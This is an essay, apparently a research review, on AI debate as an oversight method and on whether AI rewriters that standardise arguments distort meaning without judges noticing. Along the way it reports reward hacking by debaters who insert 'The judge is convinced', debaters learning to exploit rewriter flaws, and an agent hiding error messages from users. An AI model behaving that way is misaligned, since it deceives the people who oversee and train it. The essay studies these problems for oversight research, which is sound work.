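# Can human judges notice when an AI rewriter changes the meaning of an argument?

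## Why arguments would be rewritten before a judge reads them

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more about a question than the people who check their answers. Two models, called debaters, argue for opposing answers to the same question, and a person with less expertise, called the judge, reads the exchange and decides which side is right. In some experiments, people have also served as debaters. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. As Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, it assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If a debater makes a false claim, an equally knowledgeable opponent has a reason to expose it, so the judge has to follow the refutation but doesn't have to find the flaw alone.

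Someone may want a judge's verdict only for the answer, or a developer may use it to train the debaters. In training, the winning debater receives a reward, which over many debates makes the model more likely to produce whatever won. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models this way with another AI model as the judge. When a model argued without an opponent, it began to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced" into its arguments. Such a remark has no bearing on the question, but training can still reinforce it if it tends to go with a favourable verdict.

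### Why the judge has to be consistent

In the *Cognitive Science* part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, names several reasons why people may put systematic error into a training signal, including prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning. Random errors sometimes reward the wrong debater but largely cancel out over thousands of debates, whereas a judge who regularly prefers the more confident speaker trains the model to sound confident. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists "biased and context-sensitive judgement" first among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

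AISI also asks for stability, meaning that small changes in the input do not produce drastically different outputs. It holds that scalable oversight methods such as debate, which aim to let people supervise systems whose work they cannot evaluate directly, work only if they are stable. It concedes that stability may be impossible to prove, so it calls for experiments that make small changes and observe their effect on human participants. It knew of no earlier work of that kind.

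A rhetorical effect is a change in the verdict caused by how a debater words an argument, rather than by its claims or evidence. Researchers can test for one by writing up the same claim and evidence in two ways and showing each version to a different group of judges. If the verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the wording affected them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical interventions moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

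### What human judges have gained from debate so far

The most recent test, from October 2026, suggests that debate helps human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and the two wrote simultaneously, so neither could answer the other within a round.

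In the main experiment, each participant chose which of two statements seemed correct, rated their confidence, read one debate, and chose again. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. A comparison group went through consultancy, in which a single model argues for one of the two statements, whether or not it is true, and the judge can question the model.

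Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = .028). Consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. When Carro and colleagues pooled several judges' verdicts and weighted each by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges with no beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is some reason to use human judges, at least when the alternative is a weak model.

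Human judges who had read a debate were still wrong more than two times in five, compared with half the time for guessing. The statements they judged were short and factual, and the researchers wrote them without having domain experts verify them. The gain may not carry over to long technical arguments, where a developer would most want help.

Earlier experiments with debate had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, the first tests, in 2022, found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. A year later, Michael and colleagues had human debaters, many from New York University's debate team, argue about stories that the judge had not read, though the debaters could show the judge verified quotations. Judges were 84% accurate after debate and 74% accurate after consultancy. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 was the debater. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment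 of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue over claims about COVID-19 before 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. These judges were 70.1% accurate after debate and 60.0% accurate after consultancy.

All of these judges read the debaters' own words, though the experimenters controlled the form a little. Carro and colleagues capped each turn at 100 words, showed the arguments in both orders, and told debaters to keep to one coherent line of reasoning so that they could not use ambiguous language to drift towards a shared position. The rules for debaters applied before they wrote, and debaters could still choose their tone, emphasis and vocabulary.

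### How the rewriting step would work

Standardisation goes further. It means rewriting all arguments in one neutral style and format before the judge reads them, and the AI model that does this is the rewriter. The sequence is short:

1. A debater writes an argument. This text is the original.
2. The rewriter receives the original together with a fixed instruction, the same for both sides. It might tell the rewriter to keep every claim and every piece of evidence, to drop emphatic language and appeals to the reader, and to follow a set order and length.
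3. The rewriter produces a new version, the rewrite.
4. The judge reads the rewrites from both sides.
5. The judge gives a verdict, which then serves as the answer or as the training signal.

A designer also has to decide whether the opposing debater sees the original argument or the rewrite. A debater that answers the original may attack a phrase that the judge never reads. Showing it the rewrite avoids this problem, but it may then attack a claim that its opponent never made.

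Rewriting arguments before a judge reads them can make the judgments more stable. If the rewriter turns two wordings of an argument into the same text, the judge cannot react to the difference between them. But the rewriter must then be stable too. If a trivial change in the original leads it to produce a rewrite with a different claim, wording can still affect the judgment, through a step the judge does not see.

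Suppose, for example, that a debater writes, "Three of the four trials almost certainly overstate the benefit, because the manufacturer ran them," and the rewriter returns, "Most trials may overstate the benefit, because they received industry funding." The new sentence sounds like something a careful person would write, but it differs from the original in three ways. "Most trials" no longer refers to three of four particular trials, "may" is much weaker than "almost certainly", and a trial can receive industry funding without the manufacturer running it. Each of these is a meaning shift, a difference between original and rewrite in what is claimed, how strongly, about what, or on what grounds. Fidelity is the degree to which a rewrite says what the original said.

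The words "almost certainly" show why an instruction to remove only the style is hard to follow. They make the sentence more persuasive, but they also express how sure the debater is, so a rewriter can't remove this rhetoric without changing the claim.

Standardisation is best seen as a design option for debate, not an established part of it. None of the experiments above includes it. Liu and colleagues had the most direct reason to suggest it, but they recommend checklists and scoring rubrics for the judge instead. In its agenda, UK AISI proposes something related, "redactors or paraphrasers" for people who audit suspicious behaviour by AI systems. These are meant to keep sensitive information from the auditor, but they also leave a human to reach a decision about a text that software has altered.

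### Where people already do this

Researchers have used the same idea for blind evaluation, in which the evaluator must not know who wrote a text. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025) mixed answers by two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, with students' take-home exams from an algorithms course at ETH Zurich (134 student submissions for the first exam and 122 for the second). The AI answers had a recognisable look, so the researchers edited them by hand. They removed restatements of the problem, some of the headings, and exploratory reasoning that came before the solution, and they turned bullet points into paragraphs. One grader had been suspicious, but all the others reported that they could not tell the AI answers from students' work, even after learning which ones they were.

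It is less certain that the edits preserved the content. Ding and colleagues describe them as minimal and as preserving content and reasoning, but mention no separate reader who compared the edited answers with the originals. The main concern is the cut passages of thinking aloud. The course taught proofs, and graders found unjustified claims in GPT-4o's answers to seven of the eight exercises. A deleted passage could have contained a missing justification. There is no sign that this happened, but a grader who saw only the edited answer could not have known.

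Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) provide a closer match to standardisation in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which tested whether a language model could propose research as original as that of human experts. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write proposals, had an AI system generate others on the same topics, and asked 79 experts to review them blind. Because features such as a more informal tone might reveal the human authors, a language model rewrote every proposal in one style before the review. In a small test, experts who tried to tell which of the rewritten proposals came from AI were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

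Si and colleagues print the instruction they gave the rewriter, which shows how difficult such instructions are to write. They told it to change only wording and formatting, to "preserve the exact meaning", and not to add or remove details, even examples in brackets. But near the end, they also told it to change any version of Claude mentioned in a proposal to Claude 3.5, and any version of LLaMA, Meta's model family, to LLaMA-3. This is harmless and probably sensible for comparing research ideas, since an outdated model name reveals little about an idea's quality. In a debate, however, a rewriter following the same instruction could change an argument's meaning by turning a true statement about an older model into a false one about a newer model.

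The researchers saw the risk that the rewriter might alter content, so the first author compared every human proposal with its rewritten version to make sure that nothing was missing. This made him a checker, meaning a person or model that compares originals with rewrites but does not decide the debate (or, here, review the proposals). The precaution was serious but limited, because only one person did the checking, he had helped design the study, and the paper describes checking only the human proposals, not the AI ones.

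One person can also read 49 proposals in full, but nobody can read all the debates in a training run with many thousands of them. The realistic option there is a spot check, which compares the original and the rewrite in only a sample of cases. The value of a spot check depends on the checker's hit rate, which is the share of real meaning shifts they notice, and their false alarm rate, which is the share of faithful rewrites they wrongly report as shifted. Suppose 20 out of 200 rewrites contain a shift, and a checker reports 15 of those 20 along with 9 of the 180 faithful ones. The hit rate is then 75% and the false alarm rate 5%. Both rates are needed, because a checker who reports every rewrite has a hit rate of 100%. To measure them, someone has to know beforehand which rewrites are faulty, for example by planting the faults.

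These precedents only partly support standardisation for debate. Both studies aimed to hide who had written a text, and the evidence of success is that readers could not tell. A debate judge already knows that both sides are AI models, so standardisation has to remove any advantage that one side gains from its wording. A rewrite can conceal its author perfectly and still leave one side sounding more expert.

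### The judge's missing comparison

In the precedents, someone outside the evaluation also had both versions and could compare them, though only Si and colleagues report doing so systematically. A debate judge who reads only rewrites cannot make that comparison. In the drug trial example, the judge cannot tell from the sentence about industry funding that the debater had made a stronger and more specific accusation, so even a careful judge may weigh the wrong argument.

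Rewriting also removes some of the judge's indirect clues. UK AISI points out that non-experts can gauge an expert's trustworthiness partly from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, and a rewriter that works as intended evens these out. Giving the judge the originals would restore those clues and let the judge compare the originals with the rewrites, but it would also expose the judge to the debaters' own wording, which the rewriting was meant to prevent.

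## How rewriting changes what an argument says

Suppose two models debate whether a health service should pay for a new drug, and the debater in favour writes this invented argument:

> The trial's investigators report that patients over 65 who took the drug regularly probably had fewer strokes than those who often missed doses, except among patients with kidney disease. The health service should fund the drug, because older patients have no safer treatment.

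Almost every phrase limits or supports a claim. The finding is described as probable, attributed to the investigators, and limited to people over 65 without kidney disease. It is also only a correlation. People who take their tablets regularly may look after themselves better in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the drug prevented any strokes. A rewriter can change any of these details and still produce a sentence that reads well.

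| Kind of meaning shift | Wording in the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge dropped | "...had fewer strokes than those who often missed doses" | A probable finding becomes a certain one |
| Hedge added | "The health service should perhaps fund the drug" | A firm recommendation becomes a tentative one |
| Scope widened | "Patients who took the drug regularly..." | The finding covers all ages |
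| Exception omitted | The first sentence ends at "missed doses" | The finding covers people with kidney disease |
| Correlation turned into cause | "Regular use probably prevented strokes in patients over 65" | The drug gets the credit for the difference |
| Source's claim turned into the speaker's | "Patients over 65 who took the drug...", with no investigators | The debater vouches for the finding |
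| Reason removed | "The health service should fund the drug." | The point about safer treatments disappears |
| Conclusion moved towards neutrality | "The health service should weigh the drug's benefits and risks." | The debater no longer takes a side |

One rewrite can make several of these changes at once. "Regular use of the drug reduces strokes in older patients, so the health service may wish to consider funding it" is shorter and smoother than the original, but it leaves out "probably", the investigators, the kidney patients and the lack of a safer treatment. It also turns the correlation into a cause and softens the recommendation.

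A change in meaning can hurt the side it seems to help. When the rewriter drops the exception for kidney disease, the argument for the drug sounds stronger. But an opponent who knows the trial can point to the kidney patients, and the judge will blame the debater for the rewriter's mistake. If the opponent doesn't notice the omission, the judge accepts a claim that is too broad.

### What models did to human essays

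In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied people writing with a language model and models editing people's writing. For the writing study, they asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they liked. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who let the model write much of the text than among those who wrote alone.

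This result is weak evidence that rewriting moves an argument's conclusion towards neutrality. Participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them. The model was also composing text, often with no finished argument to preserve. In addition, another model, GPT-4o, judged which essays were neutral.

The editing study comes closer to standardisation. It used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each first draft and the student had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which let them compare each model's revision with the student's own. They tried five instructions:

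- revise the essay;
- rewrite it and keep to a similar word count;
- revise it for grammar;
- treat it as a first paragraph and finish the essay;
- expand on its ideas with more detail and depth.

The students made modest changes. Under the general instruction to revise, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%. They also used more emotional words, both positive and negative, whereas a standardising rewriter should use fewer. An explicit instruction to write neutrally might prevent that, but the study did not include one.

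An AI rewriter could change an essay's claims even when told to correct the grammar. One student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The model dropped "perhaps", added a condition and reversed the comparison, so the reason now contradicts the conclusion.

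Abdulhai and colleagues cite such cases and a measure of distance between texts as evidence that grammar-only edits significantly alter meaning. The example is convincing, but they don't count how many edits changed a claim. The distances were also small when the model was given only the essay. For GPT-5 mini, the average shift was 0.013, and it rose to 0.042 when the model was also given the expert's comments. Those comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so following them could mean changing the content.

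The researchers describe the instruction about word count as a request for minimal edits, but the prompt in their appendix asks the model to "rewrite this essay". The large shifts it produced therefore don't show that models make large changes even when asked for minimal edits, but they are relevant to standardisation, which also requires a full rewrite. On a second version of the distance measure, without expert comments, GPT-5 mini's average shift was 0.240 for the rewrite and 0.051 for the grammar edit. Gemini 2.5 Flash's shifts were 0.347 and 0.039. A narrow instruction keeps the output much closer to the original, but a designer who wants every argument in one style and order needs a broader one.

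### What a distance between texts can show

These distances come from embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and its training tends to place texts with similar content near each other. A common way to compare two vectors *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom divides by their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Abdulhai and colleagues instead plotted the essays in two dimensions, using the two directions in which the vectors varied most, and measured how far each essay moved. Students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction,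 into a region that contained no human essays.

A change in style also moves an essay's vector. If a model replaces "I think" with "it is evident that" in every essay, the vectors may all move in the same direction even if the essays keep their conclusions. The map can't distinguish models that give every essay the same formal register from models that push every essay towards the same opinion, because either could produce the common direction.

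In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. Using the embedding model MiniLM, van Nuenen found an average cosine similarity of between 0.84 and 0.90 between original and rewrite, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and concluded that the rewriting had mainly altered form rather than content. Abdulhai and colleagues also used MiniLM to argue the opposite, that meaning had changed.

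Neither conclusion follows from the distances alone. A similarity of 0.9 is good evidence that the rewrite has broadly the same content, but it doesn't show that every claim is unchanged. Deleting "probably" from the drug argument changes its claim, but it removes only one of 43 words and keeps the topic, so the similarity would probably stay high.

There is some direct evidence that general measures of similarity miss such details. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built separate scoring programs for 52 types of document for *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. The recipe program, for instance, treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same but penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g. General measures, including ratings by GPT-5.4, explained at most 25% of the variation in these more exact scores.

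A large embedding distance can still be a sign that a rewrite has gone badly wrong. But confirming that a rewrite preserves an argument's meaning requires comparing the two texts claim by claim, and how well people can do that is a separate question.

### Reasons lost and evidence added

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked several models to improve arguments from existing collections, including the student essays on self-driving cars, and compared the results with the originals on 57 measures. For one of these, a classifier labelled each sentence as a claim, a premise (a reason offered for a claim) or neither. After rewriting, the first drafts of the self-driving essays had an average of 4.9 fewer premises and the third drafts 8.9 fewer, while the number of ordinary claims hardly changed.

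Most of those reasons probably survived in some form. The classifier counted sentences, so two premises merged into one sentence counted as one. Llama 3.1, the strongest model in the study, merged sentences five to eight times per essay on self-driving cars and deleted a sentence less than once per essay. Huber and Niklaus suspect that merging explains the fall.

Merging can still damage an argument. Suppose a rewriter turns the end of the drug argument into "the health service should fund the drug, and older patients have no safer treatment". This keeps all the information but no longer presents the second half as a reason for the first. van Nuenen observed a similar tendency in the personal stories, whose rewrites contained fewer causal connectives, such as "because". However, this measure varied more between repeated rewrites than most of the others did. Stories also depend less on such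 words than arguments do, where a debate judge has to know which statement is the reason for which.

Huber and Niklaus conclude that the rewriting did not change the texts semantically, but their tests are weak evidence for this. The automatic measures covered such things as sentiment, coherence and the depth of the rhetorical structure, and an argument can lose an exception without much change in any of them. Huber and Niklaus also compared ten pairs of texts from each collection by hand, and found that Llama 3.1 sometimes added invented references to texts that already cited some. This would be a serious problem in a debate, because the judge would take the invented source for the debater's evidence, and the opponent might rightly attack it.

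The rewrites also scored higher for persuasiveness in almost every condition. Language models gave those scores, but two human reviewers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the rewrites 79% of the time on average. The rewriting models had been told to improve the arguments, so this result is consistent with their instructions. Designers therefore can't assume that rewriting makes an argument less persuasive.

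### Shifts towards one side

A judge comparing two rewrites might still reach a fair verdict if rewriting harmed both sides equally. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that it does in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They took human-written posts and one-sentence arguments on 13 contested topics and had nine models improve the posts or turn the arguments into posts. Like Si and colleagues in their study of research proposals, they told the models to preserve the meaning.

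To measure how AI editing changed the stance of posts, researchers trained classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They then subtracted each post's score before editing from its score afterwards. If the changes were random errors, they would mostly cancel out and the average shift would be near zero. For Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the average shift differed from zero on every topic. For example, it moved posts towards support for feminism and legal abortion, and against atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, with some exceptions.

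Tsirtsis and colleagues left posts out of their main analysis if rewriting moved them to the opposite side, because users would be unlikely to publish them. They report these reversals separately, and the reversals show the imbalance most clearly. The table shows the share of texts on each side that switched, for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study.

| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | Luna: for to against | Luna: against to for |
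|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Cloning | 2.6% | 8.4% | 3.8% | 4.0% |

Luna reversed fewer texts than Gemma on most of these topics, but its errors on feminism, climate change, gun control and the death penalty were still mostly in one direction. On cloning, its errors were balanced, and on atheism they leaned slightly in the opposite direction from Gemma's.

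These percentages would probably be lower for debate. Many of the texts were tweets, which are short and often sarcastic. One writer mocked alarm about melting ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B rewrote the tweet as sincere alarm and replaced the hashtag with "#ClimateAction". A debater who spends a hundred words defending an assigned answer gives the rewriter much more context. Some instructions also asked for a more engaging post, which encourages embellishment.

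The classifiers are also open to doubt because they rely on embeddings. They placed between 82% and 92% of the human tweets on the correct side, depending on the topic, but they might score a cheerful, polished style as support. As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues gave Gemma a range of political viewpoints before it edited the posts. The shifts changed as expected, and the one in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. So the scores respond to opinion, but human readers would still have to confirm the size of the shifts.

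A model's stated opinion doesn't reliably predict which way its edits will shift a text. The two were moderately correlated across models and topics (*r* = 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion when asked directly but tended to shift posts against it when editing.

The same instruction can also affect the two sides of a debate differently. In a separate test, Tsirtsis and colleagues studied a feature on X that uses Grok to add context to posts, testing it on 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against. Grok supported the anti-abortion posts more often, by an estimated 24 percentage points. When the researchers removed a guideline about "challenging mainstream narratives" from X's prompt, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Adding context is a different task from rewriting, but a debate rewriter would also apply one instruction to both sides, and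 its designers might not foresee the effect.

### Errors that build up over repeated edits

Laban and colleagues studied what happens when a model edits the same document many times. Each test paired an edit with its reverse. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into files by expense type and then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so any difference must be an error.

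After one such pair of edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2. After twenty edits, the scores had fallen to 80.9, 71.5 and 73.1. Most rounds left the document almost intact, but a few lowered the score by ten points or more and accounted for about 80% of the total damage. The weaker models mainly deleted content. In the strongest models, more of the damage came from content that was still present but wrong.

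If debate rewriters fail in the same way, a low average error could conceal a few seriously distorted arguments. But the benchmark, DELEGATE-52, is harder than standardisation in several ways. Its documents are much longer than a typical debate turn, and GPT-5.4's score after twenty edits fell from 91.4 on documents of about a thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Standardisation may also need only one pass instead of repeated edits. However, models did worse at reorganising a whole document than at making local changes, and a rewriter that imposes a set order has to reorganise.

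A claim can pass through the rewriter several times if debaters see only each other's rewrites. The debater for the drug makes the claim about strokes. The opponent restates the rewritten claim to attack it, and the rewriter processes that text too. The first debater then answers the restated version. If the rewriter keeps the word "probably" 95% of the time, the chance that the word survives three passes is 0.95³, or about 86%. The first debater could restore the word, since it knows what it wrote, but would have to use part of its turn to do so.

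### Random errors and errors in one direction

The harm a rewriter does depends on how many errors it makes and where they occur. In a hypothetical set of debates, "for" and "against" are each right half the time, and judges who read the originals choose correctly in 70% of cases. One rewriter makes random errors that reverse 5% of all verdicts. Another reverses 10% of the "against" verdicts and none of the "for" verdicts.

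| | Accuracy when "for" is right | Accuracy when "against" is right | Overall accuracy | Debates won by "for" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Random errors | 68% | 68% | 68% | 50% |
| Errors in one direction | 73% | 63% | 68% | 55% |

Both rewriters reduce overall accuracy by two points, so a developer who measured only that would think them equally good. But in training, the first rewriter's random errors largely cancel out (over *n* independent debates, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*), while the second's bias towards "for" stays the same size. If debaters can choose which answer to defend, they will learn to choose the one the biased rewriter favours.

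Rewriting can favour one side even when it applies the same rule to every sentence. Suppose the rewriter changes every expression of certainty to "may". The debater for the drug had only claimed that patients "probably" had fewer strokes, so this weakens its claim only slightly. Its opponent might have written that the trial definitely excluded people over 80, which anyone can check, and the rewriter would change this to "may have excluded". This does more harm to the side with the more certain evidence, which will often be the side that is right.

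Debaters could also learn through training to exploit a rewriter flaw that at first harms both sides equally. If the rewriter often drops hedges, a debater can write "probably", remain accurate in the original, and still benefit when the judge reads the bolder version. The debater needn't understand the rewriter, because training reinforces whatever originals turn into winning rewrites. Checks on the rewriter might prevent this, or they might remove only the shifts in meaning that checkers notice.

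### Whether newer models do better

The studies tested several generations of models. Huber and Niklaus relied on old open models such as Llama 3.1 and Phi-3. Abdulhai and colleagues used small, inexpensive models for the essays. Van Nuenen and Laban and colleagues included leading models from early 2026. The most recent model tested was GPT-5.6 Luna, and no study tested the strongest models available in October 2026.

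The amount of error has clearly fallen. On DELEGATE-52, GPT-4o scored 14.7 after twenty edits and GPT-5.4, released sixteen months later, scored 71.5. Gemma 3 12B reversed 60% of posts against feminism, but that doesn't mean current models would reverse as many.

There is less reason to expect the direction of the errors to disappear. Luna still reversed posts against feminism about twenty times as often as posts in favour of it. Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, such as word length and contractions, and found that the three models, each from a different company, all moved each feature in the same direction. Telling the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but left their direction mostly unchanged. Switching to another company's rewriter may therefore do little to remove a shared tendency.

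But those were changes of style. Luna's results on atheism show that the direction of an opinion shift can differ between models, so a developer would have to test the rewriter it plans to use, with the final instruction and with arguments from both sides of each question.

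## What a judge can notice from the rewrite alone

Suppose a debater writes that patients over 65 who took the stroke drug regularly had fewer strokes than those who often missed doses, and the rewriter keeps that claim intact. In a second debate, a more cautious debater writes that these patients *probably* had fewer strokes, and the rewriter drops "probably". The two judges now read the same sentence, so neither can tell from the rewrite alone whether the rewriter changed the debater's claim.

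The reasoning applies well beyond this sentence:

1. Two originals with different meanings can produce the same rewrite.
2. The rewrite can't be faithful to both. Here it matches the confident original and distorts the cautious one.
3. A judge who sees only the rewrite has to base any suspicion on that text.
4. The text is identical in both debates, so a rule that uses only the text gives the same answer in both.
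5. That answer is wrong in one of them. Reporting a distortion is a false alarm about the confident debater's sentence, and reporting none misses the change to the cautious debater's.

When the same sentence could be faithful to one original and distort another, a judge who sees only the rewrite can't separate the two cases by guessing. A judge who reports the sentence 30% of the time will catch 30% of the distorted cases and wrongly report 30% of the faithful ones. The hit rate and the false alarm rate for that sentence are equal, however careful the judge is.

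A judge who reads only the rewrites of a debate cannot notice a distortion if every rewrite from both sides would have been the same without it. If the distortion changes any of them, such as the opponent's reply, the judge may have a clue. Otherwise, the judge needs knowledge from outside the rewrites.

Standardisation makes such coincidences more common because it is meant to turn many wordings into one. That is harmless when the wordings mean the same thing, but not when removing emphasis also removes an expression of certainty.

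### The same problem in training from human feedback

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's preferences between outputs. In their model, a person sees an observation *o* and has to guess which course of events *s* lies behind it. If *G*(*s*) is the true value of those events and *B*(*s* | *o*) is the probability the person gives them after seeing *o*, then the person values the observation at

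Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) *G*(*s*), summed over all *s*.

This formula depends on the true course of events only through *o*, so two courses of events that look the same get the same value, even if one succeeded and the other failed. In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs software and hides the error messages. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the installation failed, and if the user reads a clean log optimistically, training teaches the agent to hide errors.

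A debate judge who sees the rewrite but not the original is like an evaluator who sees an observation but not the events behind it. If a cautious debater's argument and a confident one's are rewritten into the same text, both debaters receive the same reward, so training gives neither a reason to be cautious. The parallel is incomplete because the agent in the example hides its own errors, whereas a rewriter is a separate model. But the mathematical argument requires only that several inputs lead to the same output.

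Lang and colleagues also consider a case they call unrealistic, in which a person knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about it. Such a person would give correct feedback on average even without observing anything. Similarly, a judge who knew that the rewriter drops one hedge in ten could trust every bold claim a little less. The judge would be right on average but would give too little credit to debaters who meant their bold claims.

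### Traces in the text

Some distortions leave signs in the rewrite itself. The clearest sign is a contradiction, like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku introduced into the student's essay on self-driving cars, which an attentive reader could spot without the original.

A judge may notice a contradiction only by reading several sentences together. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) give an example from a Chinese news article. A translation system called an event in Hong Kong the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who read only the later sentence would have little reason to suspect an error.

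An inconsistency in a rewrite may come from the original author rather than the AI rewriter, and it looks the same to the judge either way. A student can write an essay in which the reason undermines the conclusion, and a debater with a weak case may contradict in the third turn what they said in the first.

A rewrite can also contradict something the judge knows. This will be rare, since the judge knows less than the debaters. It is also ambiguous evidence that the rewriter changed the meaning, because one of the debaters is defending a wrong answer and has reason to write false things. A judge who spots a false statement about the trial learns that the argument is bad, but still doesn't know whether the debater or the rewriter introduced the falsehood.

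A gap in the reasoning is also weak evidence that the rewriter changed the argument. If the rewriter deletes the point that older patients have no safer treatment, the judge sees an unsupported recommendation to fund the drug. But the debater might have left the reason out to meet a 100-word limit, or might never have had one.

Debate also offers a trace that an ordinary text can't. Suppose the opponent replies, "The exception for kidney patients shows how fragile this finding is," but no exception appears in the argument the judge has read. Something has gone missing, and the reply even indicates what. This works only if the opponent saw the original. An opponent who read the rewrite would not know about the exception either, unless it knew the trial. And a puzzling reply can have other causes: debaters sometimes attack a claim nobody made, and the rewriter may have distorted the reply instead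 of the argument. (Giving debaters a formal right to object is a separate safeguard.)

The most useful thing a judge knows from outside the text may be which side each debater is on. In the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues, rewriting sometimes moved posts to the opposite side of an issue. Someone scrolling past such a post would have no reason to suspect it, but a judge would be surprised to see the debater for the drug arguing against it. Debaters do concede points, but when one argues the opponent's whole case, a bad rewrite is a much more likely explanation than a concession.

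Most of the smaller meaning shifts leave no sign in the rewrite, because the changed sentence is still grammatical, plausible and consistent with its neighbours. Judges are therefore more likely to notice a rewrite that contains a large error than one that slightly overstates a claim, even if the overstatement is enough to decide the debate.

### How much a trace should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a trace should change a judge's mind. Suppose that 10% of rewrites are distorted, and that a trace appears in 20% of the distorted rewrites and 5% of the faithful ones. These figures are invented, but they make the calculation concrete. Out of 1,000 rewrites:

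| | Trace | No trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Faithful | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

A trace raises the chance of distortion from 10% to 20/65, or about 31%. This is a reason to look closer, but the rewrite is still probably faithful, because faithful rewrites outnumber distorted ones nine to one and traces are only four times as common in distorted ones.

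When a rewrite shows no trace of distortion, the chance that it is distorted falls only from 10% to 80/935, or 8.6%. A judge who trusted every such rewrite would miss 80 of the 100 distortions.

The result depends heavily on how often bad originals produce the same oddities. If 20% of faithful rewrites also contained these traces, finding one would leave the chance of distortion at 10%. Debates could come closer to that rate than ordinary writing does, because someone has to defend the wrong answer. Also, if judges learn to excuse contradictions as the rewriter's fault, training will punish debaters less for contradicting themselves.

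### What readers of translations miss

Researchers do not seem to have measured these rates for debate judges. The nearest evidence comes from machine translation, whose users often can't read the source text and must judge the translation from the output alone. Translation researchers distinguish *fluency*, how natural the output sounds, from *adequacy*, how well it preserves the source's meaning. Adequacy corresponds to fidelity.

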